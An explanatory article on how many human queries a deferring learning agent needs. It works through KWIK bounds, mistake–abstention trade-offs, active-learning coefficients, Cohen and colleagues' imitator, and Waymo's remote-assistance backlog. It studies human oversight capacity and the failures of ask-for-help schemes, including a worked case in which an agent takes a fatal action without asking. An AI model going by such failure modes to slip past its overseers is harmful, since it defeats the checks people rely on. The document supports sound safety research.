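# How many human queries a deferring agent needs, and whether people can answer them

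## What a deferring agent asks, and what has to be counted

A deferring agent is a learning system that hands a decision to a human when it is not confident enough to decide itself. The human is its mentor, and each request for the mentor to make or show one decision is a query. Researchers in learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what a learner can achieve and what resources it needs, have studied such agents since at least 2008. Some of their papers call the mentor a demonstrator, an expert or a teacher. The design appeals to people who work on AI safety because the machine does most of the work and a person handles the doubtful cases. Its value depends on how many cases are doubtful, because an agent that asks about everything is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work.

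### Why an agent would ask instead of trying

Most learning algorithms learn by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or not, that a learner can recover from any error. That assumption fails for a car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well the next day.

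Their illustration is a problem known as "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot observe anything beforehand that distinguishes them. Trying an action would reveal which is which, but the agent gets no second attempt if it chooses wrong. No learning rule, however clever, can solve this without outside information. A mentor who already knows which action to take can supply that information by answering one query.

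Small risks also add up over many decisions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) scores an agent by its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which it calculates by multiplying together the probabilities that each decision avoids one. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk at every decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million decisions without a catastrophe. But the agent only has to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, and the mentor may be far from perfect.

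### The ask-or-act loop

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe the loop in what is probably its simplest form. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is one candidate account of how the mentor would decide in every situation the agent could meet, so it is a complete rulebook and not a guess about one case. At each decision the agent goes through these steps:

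1. It works out what each hypothesis still on the list predicts the mentor would do.
2. If the predictions all agree, it acts on them. It may not know which hypothesis is correct, but for this decision it doesn't matter.
3. If the predictions differ, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. It strikes off every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Suppose the agent clears out a company's old files, and a deleted file is gone for good. Its mentor is the company's archivist, and the agent has three hypotheses about her. Under A, she deletes every file more than ten years old. Under B, she does the same but keeps contracts. Under C, she keeps both contracts and personnel records. She actually follows B. Before it has seen any of her decisions, the agent gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. These probabilities are the prior, and the ones it holds after seeing some of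 her decisions are the posterior.

| File | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | What happens | Posterior for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, 12 years old | delete | delete | delete | The agent deletes it without asking | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Contract, 15 years old | delete | keep | keep | The agent asks; she keeps it | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Personnel record, 11 years old | (struck off) | delete | keep | The agent asks; she deletes it | 0, 1, 0 |

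After two queries, one hypothesis remains and the agent never asks again. It could not have needed more than two. The agent asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and the archivist's answer can match only some of them, so every query removes at least one. One of the three hypotheses is correct, so there are at most two to remove. If the archivist had followed A, her answer about the contract would have removed both B and C, and one query would have been enough.

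Real people are less consistent than the archivist in this example, so a single answer seldom disproves a hypothesis. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that the hypothesis gave to what the mentor actually did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If A had allowed a one-in-ten chance that the archivist keeps an old contract, her keeping it would cut A from 50% to about 9%, and A would stay on the list. The agent therefore needs a rule for which hypotheses are still worth consulting and how closely they must agree. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016) sketches such a rule with 100 experts. The learner answers when all the experts with a good record so far give predictions within a small margin of one another. Otherwise, it waits for the human's answer and adjusts the experts' standing.

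All of this assumes that the correct hypothesis is on the list, an assumption called realizability. Suppose the archivist also keeps anything the company's founder signed, a habit that none of the three hypotheses includes. When a twenty-year-old letter from the founder comes up, A, B and C all predict deletion, and the agent deletes it without a query. Li and colleagues require the limit on queries to hold even when the true rule is missing from the list, and they accept that the agent's answers may then be wrong. So a low number of queries is poor evidence that an agent has understood its mentor, because an agent also stops asking when its hypotheses share a mistake. Sometimes the mentor's answers rule out every hypothesis, and the agent learns that its list was wrong, but it can't learn this from the founder's letter because it never asks about it.

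### Environments that restart, and environments that do not

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an agent that copies a mentor whose choices may be partly random. It uses a driving agent to illustrate the difference between environments that restart and those that don't. The agent's environment restarts if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car.

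Restarts make learning much easier. Damage from one attempt does not carry over into the next, and because every attempt begins from the same kind of position, earlier attempts are representative of later ones. The designers can then train the agent with the mentor at hand and deploy it without one, so the agent makes all its queries before release.

Without restarts, this division no longer makes sense. One mistake can change the whole course of events, and the agent's own actions shape which situations it meets next, so deployment may look nothing like training. A good enough simulator can sometimes supply the missing restarts, and that may be enough for a machine with a narrow job in a closed setting. Cohen and colleagues allow for this, but doubt that it works for, say, an agent that takes over a software salesperson's emails, because nobody can restart a relationship with a real client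 and no simulation would anticipate everything that clients want. Plaut and colleagues have a similar worry about laboratory training, since a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet something that the laboratory did not contain.

An agent in such a setting has to keep the option of asking. Its training therefore never ends, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The agent becomes less likely to query as it learns, and it gradually shifts from mostly training to mostly working, but a mentor must always remain available.

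Even the archive agent, with its limit of two queries, has this problem on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues let an adversary choose the order of the cases, so their proof limits the number of queries but not their timing. If the first old personnel record turns up six years in, the archivist has to be reachable then.

### Four quantities

"How many questions will it ask?" is therefore ambiguous. At least four quantities matter, and a scheme can look manageable on one and be unworkable on another.

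Total queries is the number of queries the agent makes over a stated period. Multiplying it by the time per answer gives the hours of human work needed. We can compare those hours with the oversight budget, which is the number of hours people have available to answer queries in that period.

The query rate is the share of decisions on which the agent asks a human. Most theoretical claims that an agent becomes self-sufficient are about this rate. Plaut and colleagues require the total number of queries to be sublinear, which means that it grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the rate tends to zero. The total can still grow without limit. If it grew as the square root of the number of decisions, an agent would ask 1,000 times in its first million decisions and 10,000 times in its first hundred million. The rate would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the mentor would have answered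 ten times as many questions.

The query rate also depends on what counts as a decision. In a toy experiment, Cohen and colleagues ran their imitator for 32,768 time steps, and it made about 487 queries on average, or 1.5% of steps. But on roughly five steps in eight, no client wanted anything, so there was nothing to decide. As a share of the roughly 12,300 requests, the rate is 4%.

Peak load is the number of queries that arrive in the busiest hour or minute from all the agents that share a mentor, and it can't be calculated from an annual average.

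The last quantity is how long the agent can leave a decision open before the delay does harm. This might be months for a file in an archive and a few seconds for a car in a junction. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, which proposes a loop much like the one above, concedes that predictors may disagree at an "inopportune time" to pause for a human. Its partial remedy is to guess which questions will come up and ask the human the contentious ones early.

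The standard mathematical set-up leaves out peak load and waiting time. In the protocol of Plaut and colleagues, the agent observes a situation, decides whether to query, receives any answer from the mentor and then acts, all within one time step. The next situation arrives only after that, so no queue forms and the mentor is always available.

Both of the missing quantities mattered for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Asking had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service. Fortune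 (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, considered this an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault.

One bad Saturday would hardly have changed Waymo's total for the year, and staffing was probably adequate for an ordinary day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, which can work only if the cars seldom need help at the same time. (These workers give advice that the car may reject, so they are not strictly mentors, but the queue forms in the same way.) Nobody outside the industry can check how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an investigation that began in February 2026, records that all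 seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Several of them explained that a car that cannot reach a human in time will typically pull over. That is a reasonable fallback for one car with a bad connection, but it is less reassuring when the cause of the delay affects a whole fleet in the same few streets.

### A running example with a fixed budget

This example uses invented numbers. An agent makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and has one full-time mentor, who works 1,800 hours a year and does nothing except answer queries. Each query takes the mentor two minutes. In 1,800 hours, or 108,000 minutes, the mentor can answer 54,000 queries, which is enough for 5.4% of the agent's decisions.

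Some theoretical proposals assume far fewer queries than this. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an early statement of the problem in AI safety, describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day for an owner who has time to answer only one of them. That is 0.001% of decisions, a share 5,400 times smaller.

The total of 54,000 is a maximum. It assumes that another question is always waiting when the mentor finishes one, and that questions can wait until the mentor is at work, which is about a fifth of the hours in a year. Answering an agent's questions at night as well would take more people.

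Suppose the agent asks 50,000 questions in a year, within the budget and at a rate of 5%. Of these, 48,000 come evenly over 225 working days of eight hours, and the other 2,000 all come on one day, perhaps because a supplier has changed its forms. The mentor can answer 240 a day and already receives about 213, which leaves room for 27 more, so the backlog from the one bad day takes about 75 working days to clear. One mentor is enough if the decisions can wait that long, but far too few if each has to be made within the hour, even though the total and the rate are the same.

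## Bounding the queries when the hypotheses can be listed

The archive agent had three hypotheses and needed at most two queries, but a list of three is unrealistically short. Suppose the designers list twenty yes-or-no facts about the archivist that might affect her decisions, such as whether she keeps contracts. Every combination of answers is a separate hypothesis, so there are 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, and each additional fact doubles the number.

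If the number of queries grows with the number of facts, which is the logarithm of the length of the list, the agent asks about 20 questions. If it grows with the length of the list, the agent may ask a million. The mentor in the running example can answer 54,000 questions a year. Answering 20 would take 40 minutes, and answering a million would take 18.5 years.

### Majority vote

The logarithmic bound is easy to get if the agent may make mistakes. The halving algorithm makes no queries. At each decision, the agent follows a majority vote of the hypotheses still on its list. If the action turns out to be wrong, the agent removes every hypothesis that voted for it, which is at least half the list. With N hypotheses, this can happen at most log2 N times before only the correct one remains. For N = 1,000,000, log2 N is just under 20, so the agent makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of the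 number or order of decisions.

Nineteen mistakes are far too many if a single one can be fatal. The algorithm also needs someone to tell the agent about each mistake. If nobody notices that a deleted file mattered, the agent rules out no hypotheses and will delete the next such file too.

### No mistakes allowed

Li and colleagues designed the KWIK framework, short for "knows what it knows", for learners that must not make errors. At every step, the learner must either give a correct answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only if it says "I don't know". One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The framework rates a learner by how many times it can say "I don't know" when an adversary picks the cases to maximize that number.

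The archive agent followed their enumeration algorithm, except that the algorithm outputs "I don't know" where the agent made a query. The argument that limited the agent to two queries works for a list of any length. Every "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis and never the correct one, so with N hypotheses the algorithm outputs it at most N − 1 times. The algorithm also makes no mistakes, because it gives an answer only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the correct one is always among them.

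On this guarantee alone, a budget of 54,000 queries is enough for fifteen yes-or-no facts about the mentor (32,768 hypotheses) but not for sixteen (65,536).

But N − 1 is a worst case, and some lists need far fewer queries. Suppose the archive has twenty categories of file, and the archivist either keeps or deletes everything in a category, so there are 1,048,576 possible rules. When the first contract comes up, half of the rules predict "keep" and half predict "delete", so her answer removes half the list. The agent asks only about the first file in each category, so it makes 20 queries and no mistakes, in whatever order the files arrive.

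Now suppose that a court has ordered the archivist to keep one file out of a million, and the agent doesn't know which. Each hypothesis names a different file. When a file comes up, one hypothesis predicts "keep" and 999,999 predict "delete", so the agent has to ask. She deletes it, and one hypothesis goes. The agent may have to ask 999,999 times. (In real life she would simply tell it the file number, but a query, as defined here, shows the agent only one decision.)

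Ordinary-looking rules can require many queries in the same way. Li and colleagues consider rules of the form "yes, if all of these conditions hold", built from n yes-or-no features. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that isn't allowed to guess can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million queries.

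Listing hypotheses can still need far fewer queries than memorising answers. In another of their examples, one of a bar's regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups of drinkers, and an agent that only memorised outcomes might have to ask about every group. There are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 379 queries, less than 1% of the budget.

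Answers that carry more information than a yes or no also reduce the number of queries needed. If the unknown is a point on a plane and each answer gives its distance from some location, three answers are enough to identify it, even though there are infinitely many hypotheses.

### Trading queries for mistakes

Majority vote makes up to log2 N mistakes and no queries, while enumeration makes no mistakes and up to N − 1 queries. Between these extremes, *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that an agent that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1)) queries.

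For k = 1 and N = 1,000,000, the formula gives 2,000 queries. The agent sets a threshold at the square root of N, which is 1,000. If fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are in the minority, it acts with the majority. Otherwise it asks, and the answer removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, because both sides have at least that many. So it can ask at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If it acts with the majority and is wrong, only the minority hypotheses remain, and there are fewer than 1,000 of them. The agent then switches to enumeration, which takes fewer than 1,000 further queries.

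Lowering the threshold as the list shrinks reduces the total to about the square root of 2N, or 1,414. The same number appears in a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in turn, but a second egg lets them skip floors until the first one breaks and only then go one floor at a time.

| Mistakes the agent may make | Queries, at most, for N = 1,000,000 | Mentor's time at two minutes each |
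|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 18.5 years |
| 1 | 2,000 | 67 hours |
| 2 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 3 | 126 | 4 hours |
| 19 | 0 | none |

Allowing the agent one mistake cuts the worst-case number of queries from more than eighteen times the budget to less than 4% of it. Whether this reduction is usable depends on which mistake the agent makes. In the court-order archive, an agent allowed one mistake needs no queries. It deletes every file that comes up, and its one mistake is to destroy the file that the court wanted. Sayedi and colleagues use a problem of this form to show how much allowing one mistake can reduce the number of queries. The agent can't choose which decision it gets wrong, and in this case every other decision was trivial. Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the agent learns the correct answer after every decision, including those it makes alone. A real mentor could provide those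 answers only by checking every decision.

Their formula holds for any finite list, but the best possible figure for a particular list can be lower. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) shows how to calculate it. The method represents an adversary's possible sequences of cases as a tree and finds how many queries and mistakes the adversary can force.

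They also study what happens when the correct hypothesis is not on the list. Suppose the mentor departs from the nearest listed hypothesis in up to *l* cases, as the archivist does with the founder's letters. For some lists, any agent that asks only finitely many questions must then make at least *l* mistakes, because an exception can always turn up after the agent has stopped asking.

### How even the splits have to be

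The number of queries for the category archive is logarithmic because every query splits the surviving hypotheses evenly, but the split does not have to be exact. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) defines the split constant of a question as the share of hypotheses on the smaller side. If this share is at least c for every query, each answer leaves at most 1 − c of the list, and the number of queries is at most about ln N divided by −ln(1 − c). For a million hypotheses, that is 20 queries if c is a half, 132 if it is a tenth and 1,375 if it is a hundredth. Even fairly lopsided questions fit within the budget of 54,000 queries, as long as each removes at least one survivor in about 3,900. Cases like the court order, where each answer removes one hypothesis in a million, need far more queries.

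A deferring agent has to ask about whichever case comes next, so it can't choose its questions. In generalized binary search, by contrast, the learner picks the question that best splits the list of hypotheses. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a condition under which a nearly even split is almost always available.

Suppose the archivist deletes every file from before a certain date, and the agent has a list of a million possible dates. If the agent could choose which files to ask about, it would pick one from the middle of the remaining range each time and find the date in 20 queries. If the files instead arrive from oldest to newest, each one tests only the next possible date, and the same agent with the same list may ask 999,999 times.

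### Cases that arrive at random

Real files seldom arrive in the worst possible order. Active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples a human labels, usually assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. This assumption greatly changes the number of queries needed to learn the cutoff date.

The agent needs to ask about a new file only if its date is closer to the true cutoff than every earlier date on the same side. Among the first t files, at most two are the closest on their side. If the files arrive in random order, the newest is no more likely than any other to be one of these, so the chance of a query is at most 2/t. Over a million files, this adds up to at most about 28 expected queries. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) states the general result as at most 2 log T expected queries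 in T decisions, compared with a number proportional to T if an adversary picks the cases.

The agent's rule has not changed. It still asks only when the survivors disagree, and active-learning researchers call this rule CAL, after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. What is new is a way to estimate how often the survivors will disagree. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits the main tool, the disagreement coefficient, to Hanneke's work of 2007. Its definition has three steps:

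1. Define the distance between two hypotheses as the probability that they give different predictions on a random case.
2. Take every hypothesis within some distance r of the correct one, and find the probability that a random case makes any of these hypotheses disagree.
3. Divide that probability by r. The disagreement coefficient, written θ, is the largest value this ratio takes for any r.

So once all the survivors are within r of the truth, the agent asks on at most a share θr of its decisions. A small θ means that the query rate falls quickly as the remaining hypotheses improve. With a large θ, hypotheses that are almost entirely right still disagree, between them, about nearly everything. The three archives come out very differently, although each has a list of about a million hypotheses:

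| The archivist's rule | Queries in the worst order | Queries in random order | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything before one date | 999,999 | about 28 | 2 |
| Keep or delete each of 20 equally common categories | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep one file in a million | 999,999 | about 500,000 on average | 500,000 |

Random order only halves the number of queries for the court-order archive. Any two of its hypotheses differ on two files in a million, so each is almost perfectly accurate, but for every file there are at least two hypotheses that differ on it.

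Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, calculate the number of queries from θ. Each batch of 2θ × ln(N/δ) queries halves the largest error among the remaining hypotheses, where N is the number of hypotheses at the start and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the designers want to reduce the error to one in a million, so that the agent would make about one mistake a year if it stopped asking. This takes 20 batches. With a million hypotheses, θ = 2 and a total failure chance of 5% split across the batches, the agent needs about 1,600 queries, or 3% of the budget. A learner that had the mentor label random cases would need about 17 million. The active learner's count is proportional to θ, so it would use the whole budget at a θ of about 68.

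Designers will seldom know θ because, as Jamieson and colleagues point out, it is often impossible to calculate outside very tidy problems. θ can also be infinite when the list of hypotheses is infinite, as it is for rules whose answer is "yes" between two unknown limits.

A related quantity, the star number, applies to the least favourable distribution of cases. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the list contains a baseline hypothesis and, for each case in the set, another hypothesis that differs from the baseline on that case and no other in the set. With random cases, according to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, an agent can guarantee a sublinear number of queries only if the star number is finite. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) notes that it is infinite for many common rules, including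 linear separators, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For some of these rules, θ is still bounded under a favourable distribution. For example, it is at most the square root of the number of dimensions for linear separators that pass through the centre of a sphere when cases are spread evenly over its surface.

On some problems, choosing the questions brings no benefit. *Activized Learning* reports that, for many problems, active learning needs as many labels as passive learning in the worst case. The result is stronger for active learners that decide for themselves when they have asked enough, since for some rules and distributions none of them does better than a passive learner. A deferring agent is close to this type, because it has to judge for itself whether it knows the answer.

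### Episodes in which one decision leads to the next

In all these examples, the next file does not depend on what the agent did with the last one. When an agent drives or negotiates, each action affects the next situation. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) extended the theory to episodes of T steps, after which the environment restarts.

An active learner needs plenty of typical cases to choose its questions from. Here those are the situations the expert would reach, and getting to step 50 the expert's way takes 50 queries, one for each decision. Judah and colleagues avoid querying every step by running the agent's current policy in a simulator and asking the expert about only some of the situations that come up. The agent then learns a new policy and repeats the process, for T rounds in all. After one round it mostly agrees with the expert about the first step,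 so the situations it meets at the second step are typical, and later rounds extend the agreement to later steps.

If the agent's total reward per episode may fall short of the expert's by up to ε, this method needs O(T log(T³/ε)) labels, compared with O(T³/ε) for the earlier passive method. These bounds omit constant factors, so the following numbers are rough. With T = 100 steps, a maximum reward of one per step and a permitted loss of 1%, the passive method needs a million labels and the active one about 1,400. At 1,000 steps they need 100 million and 18,000, and only the active method fits the budget. At 10,000 steps even the active method needs about 230,000.

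The saving requires that the expert is consistent, the correct policy is on the list, and the disagreement coefficient is finite for the situations that arise in every round. If active learning brings no advantage in any round, the method can need up to T times as many labels as the passive one. Cohen and colleagues add that both counts apply only to environments that restart. The counts cover the labels needed for training and don't estimate how many queries an agent would make if it had to keep asking after release.

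### Recent results on costly experts

Work from 2025 and 2026 includes a penalty for consulting an expert in the problem itself. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) studies a support system that starts with no knowledge and can pass any customer's question to an expert. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents a point in d-dimensional space. The system answers alone only if the new point lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the earlier points that share an expert answer. If the true region for each answer is convex, as the method assumes, the system never makes a mistake.

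In one dimension, the expected number of calls over T questions is at most twice the number of possible answers times ln(T + 1). With two possible answers and a million questions, that is about 55 calls. In d dimensions the count grows as (log T)^d, and substantial savings begin only after a number of questions that is exponential in d. The embeddings in the experiments had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. A million is only about e^14, so a year's questions would be far too few, and the cautious agent would pass nearly everything to the expert. The savings returned only in a practical version that risks mistakes by guessing when a point is much closer to one region than to the others. It worked best with fairly aggressive guessing, even though a wrong guess was penalized ten times as heavily as a call.

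These savings depend on the questions arriving at random. Réveillard and colleagues show that when an adversary chooses the questions, the total cost grows in proportion to T even in one dimension. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) considers a mixture in which ordinary cases arrive at random and an adversary adds others. If the learner doesn't know the distribution of ordinary cases and the adversary fixes its cases in advance, the learner can keep mistakes to about T^α and abstentions on ordinary cases to about d × T^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1. The VC dimension d is the largest number of cases on which the hypotheses produce every possible combination of answers, and it is one for the cutoff date.

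The product of the two figures is d × T for any α, and a matching lower bound shows that for some lists no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With d = 1 and a million decisions, 54,000 abstentions correspond to about 19 mistakes. Even 54,000 understates the mentor's workload, because it excludes abstentions on the adversary's cases, which aren't penalized but which a person would still have to answer.

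Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, found a similar trade-off for a learner that sees the right answer only when it abstains, as is usual for a deferring agent. If the learner makes T^μ mistakes over T decisions, it abstains about T^(1−μ) more times than the best error-free rule on its list. Over a million decisions, a learner that made 1,000 mistakes would need roughly 1,000 extra queries.

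### An inconsistent mentor

If the mentor's decisions are partly random, the agent has to estimate how often she would choose each action instead of simply ruling out hypotheses. For a single kind of situation with two possible actions, Li and colleagues show that (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ) queries are enough to estimate the probability to within ε, with a chance δ of failure. An estimate to within five percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure, takes 738 queries. If the agent had to learn each kind of situation separately, the year's budget would cover 73 kinds.

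*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies agents that sort their cases by confidence and share a busy pool of experts. At some confidence levels, the ideal policy is always to act alone. Over T decisions, an agent that performs well across every possible problem must still collect on the order of log T expert answers at each of those levels, because otherwise it could not rule out that its confidence was misplaced. Log T is only about 14 for a million decisions, but it grows without limit, so the agent can never permanently stop asking.

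## Bounding the queries by the prior weight of the truth

An agent that knows nothing about its mentor might have to consider every computer program that could describe how she decides. There are infinitely many, so a bound based on the length of the list no longer helps. The agent can still give each program a prior probability, as long as the probabilities add up to one. A common choice is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program length, so a 20-bit program gets roughly one part in a million.

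The prior weight of the truth, w, is the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. With N equally likely hypotheses, w is 1/N. Removing hypotheses one at a time then takes a number of queries proportional to 1/w, while halving the list with every answer takes a number proportional to log(1/w).

Cohen and colleagues proved a bound in terms of w for their imitator, whose environment never restarts. Their bound is far higher than 1/w, but their agent asked few questions when they ran it.

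### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

At each decision, their imitator goes through these steps:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to the mentor taking that action.
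3. It picks an action at random with these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks the mentor with the probability left over.
4. If it asked, it updates the weights. It learns nothing about the mentor from decisions that it makes alone.

Suppose the archive agent has four hypotheses about what the archivist does with old contracts:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Chance that she keeps the contract | Chance that she deletes it |
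|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 8% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 95% |

If α is 0.05, hypothesis 4 is not in the top set, because its 2% is less than a twentieth of the total. The lowest figures among the other three are 70% for keeping the contract and 10% for deleting it, so the agent keeps it with probability 70%, deletes it with probability 10% and asks with the remaining 20%. If α is 0.01, hypothesis 4 joins the set, the lowest figures become 5% for keeping and 10% for deleting, and the agent asks with probability 85%. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious, so it asks more often.

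As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the agent is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be to take it. But the true hypothesis can lose weight through bad luck, because a mentor who acts partly at random will sometimes do things that a wrong hypothesis predicted better. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. This bound guarantees nothing unless α is below w. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires α to be at most one in a hundred million.

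A commenter in a 2021 online discussion of the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, worked out what can happen if α is too large. In the example, 10^10 equally likely hypotheses have all predicted the mentor perfectly so far, and all but the true one are about to recommend the same fatal action. With α = 10^−4, the top set holds only 10,000 hypotheses and almost certainly excludes the true one, so the agent takes the fatal action without asking. With α = 10^−11, the set holds all 10^10, including the true one, which gives the fatal action a probability of zero, so the agent asks.

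### The limit on the query probabilities

Write θ for the probability that the agent asks at a given decision, and |A| for the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues limits the expected sum of the cubes of θ over an endless run:

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The parts of the formula come from different steps of the proof:

1. Suppose first that the agent could see every decision the mentor makes. A weighted average of the leading hypotheses then converges to the mentor's true probabilities, and its squared errors add up to at most 6/w + 3.
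2. One hypothesis in that average can be much further off than the average is. Allowing for this costs a factor of 1/α², and allowing for up to 1/α hypotheses in the top set costs another 1/α. The remaining constants turn 6/w + 3 into 24/w + 12.
3. The query probability adds up the shortfalls on all the actions, which brings in the factor |A|.
4. In fact, the agent sees the mentor's decision only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. The limit on squares therefore applies to θ × θ², and so to θ³.

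Because α has to be below w, the limit rises steeply as w falls. If α is w/100, then α⁻³ is a million divided by w³, and multiplying by 24/w gives a limit proportional to 1/w⁴, so halving the prior weight of the truth multiplies the limit by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this quartic dependence a weakness. They found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest that a period of consecutive queries at the start would usually raise the weight of the truth a great deal.

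Part of the reason is that a single dissenting hypothesis in the top set is enough to trigger a query. A learner that predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses typically makes errors in proportion to log(1/w), whereas one that follows the single most probable hypothesis can make errors in proportion to 1/w. Cohen and colleagues think their agent resembles the second kind because of how little it takes to trigger a query.

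### From cubes to a number of queries

The mentor's workload depends on the sum of θ, which is the expected number of queries, and not on the sum of its cubes. Hölder's inequality connects the two. For any T numbers that are not negative,

θ₁ + … + θ_T ≤ T^(2/3) × (θ₁³ + … + θ_T³)^(1/3)

The two sides are equal when θ is the same at every decision. If the cubes add up to 1,000 over a million decisions, the total is largest when θ is always 0.1, which gives 100,000 queries. The inequality also holds in expectation, because the average of a cube root is never more than the cube root of the average. If S is the right-hand side of Theorem 1, the expected number of queries in T decisions is therefore at most T^(2/3) × S^(1/3).

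This limit is sublinear, so the query rate must tend to zero. But an agent that always asks makes T queries, and the limit is below T only when T is larger than S. In the running example, with two actions, a million equally likely hypotheses and α = w/100, S is about 5 × 10^31. An agent making a million decisions a year could therefore ask every time for about 5 × 10^25 years without exceeding the limit.

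A better prior would not lower the figure enough to make it useful. Even if w were almost 1 and α were 0.01, S would be 72 million, and the limit would rule nothing out for 72 years.

The same total matters for safety. Suppose hypothesis 2 in the table is true, so the archivist keeps an old contract 70% of the time. The agent keeps it without asking 70% of the time and asks her 20% of the time, and when asked she keeps it 70% of the time. The contract is therefore kept 84% of the time, which is 1.2 times her rate. Each decision can multiply the probability of a sequence of events by at most 1 + θ, so over a whole run the multiplier is at most e raised to the sum of the θs.

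Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that events very unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge, provided that the world and the mentor react to an action the same way whoever chose it. If Q is the limit on expected queries, the guarantee is informative only for events whose probability under the mentor is below e^(−Q). With the values of Q above, almost the only events that qualify are things the mentor would never do. Those events keep a probability of zero whatever the value of Q, as long as the truth is in the top set.

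Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* how many queries it takes to keep the agent's risk of catastrophe within 1 + η times the mentor's. He expected at least on the order of 1/η, or about 100 queries for a risk within 1% of the mentor's and about a million for a risk within one part in a million. Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, doubted that any approach could do better, and he had not proved that his own could do this well.

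### A travel agency with half a million hypotheses

In the toy experiment of Cohen and colleagues, the mentor works for a travel agency and arranges restaurants for three clients. For each request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. A hypothesis assigns one of these three values to each of the 12 combinations of client and question, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. The 17 possible actions are the 16 sets of answers and doing nothing when no client has called.

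The experimenters set α to 10^−14. At step 1,000 of one run, hypotheses in the top set assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to one particular set of answers for the second client. The agent would therefore choose those answers on its own with a probability of only 11%. The average of about 487 queries given earlier (486.75 ± 52.63) comes from 20 runs. Clients would quit if they saw strong evidence that the recommendations did not match their tastes, and none quit.

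| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| log2 N, the number of perfectly even splits needed | 19 |
| Measured queries | 487 |
| Steps in the run | 32,768 |
| N, the number of hypotheses | 531,441 |
| Limit on expected queries, from Hölder's inequality | 6 × 10^19 |
| Limit on the sum of cubes, from Theorem 1 | 2 × 10^50 |

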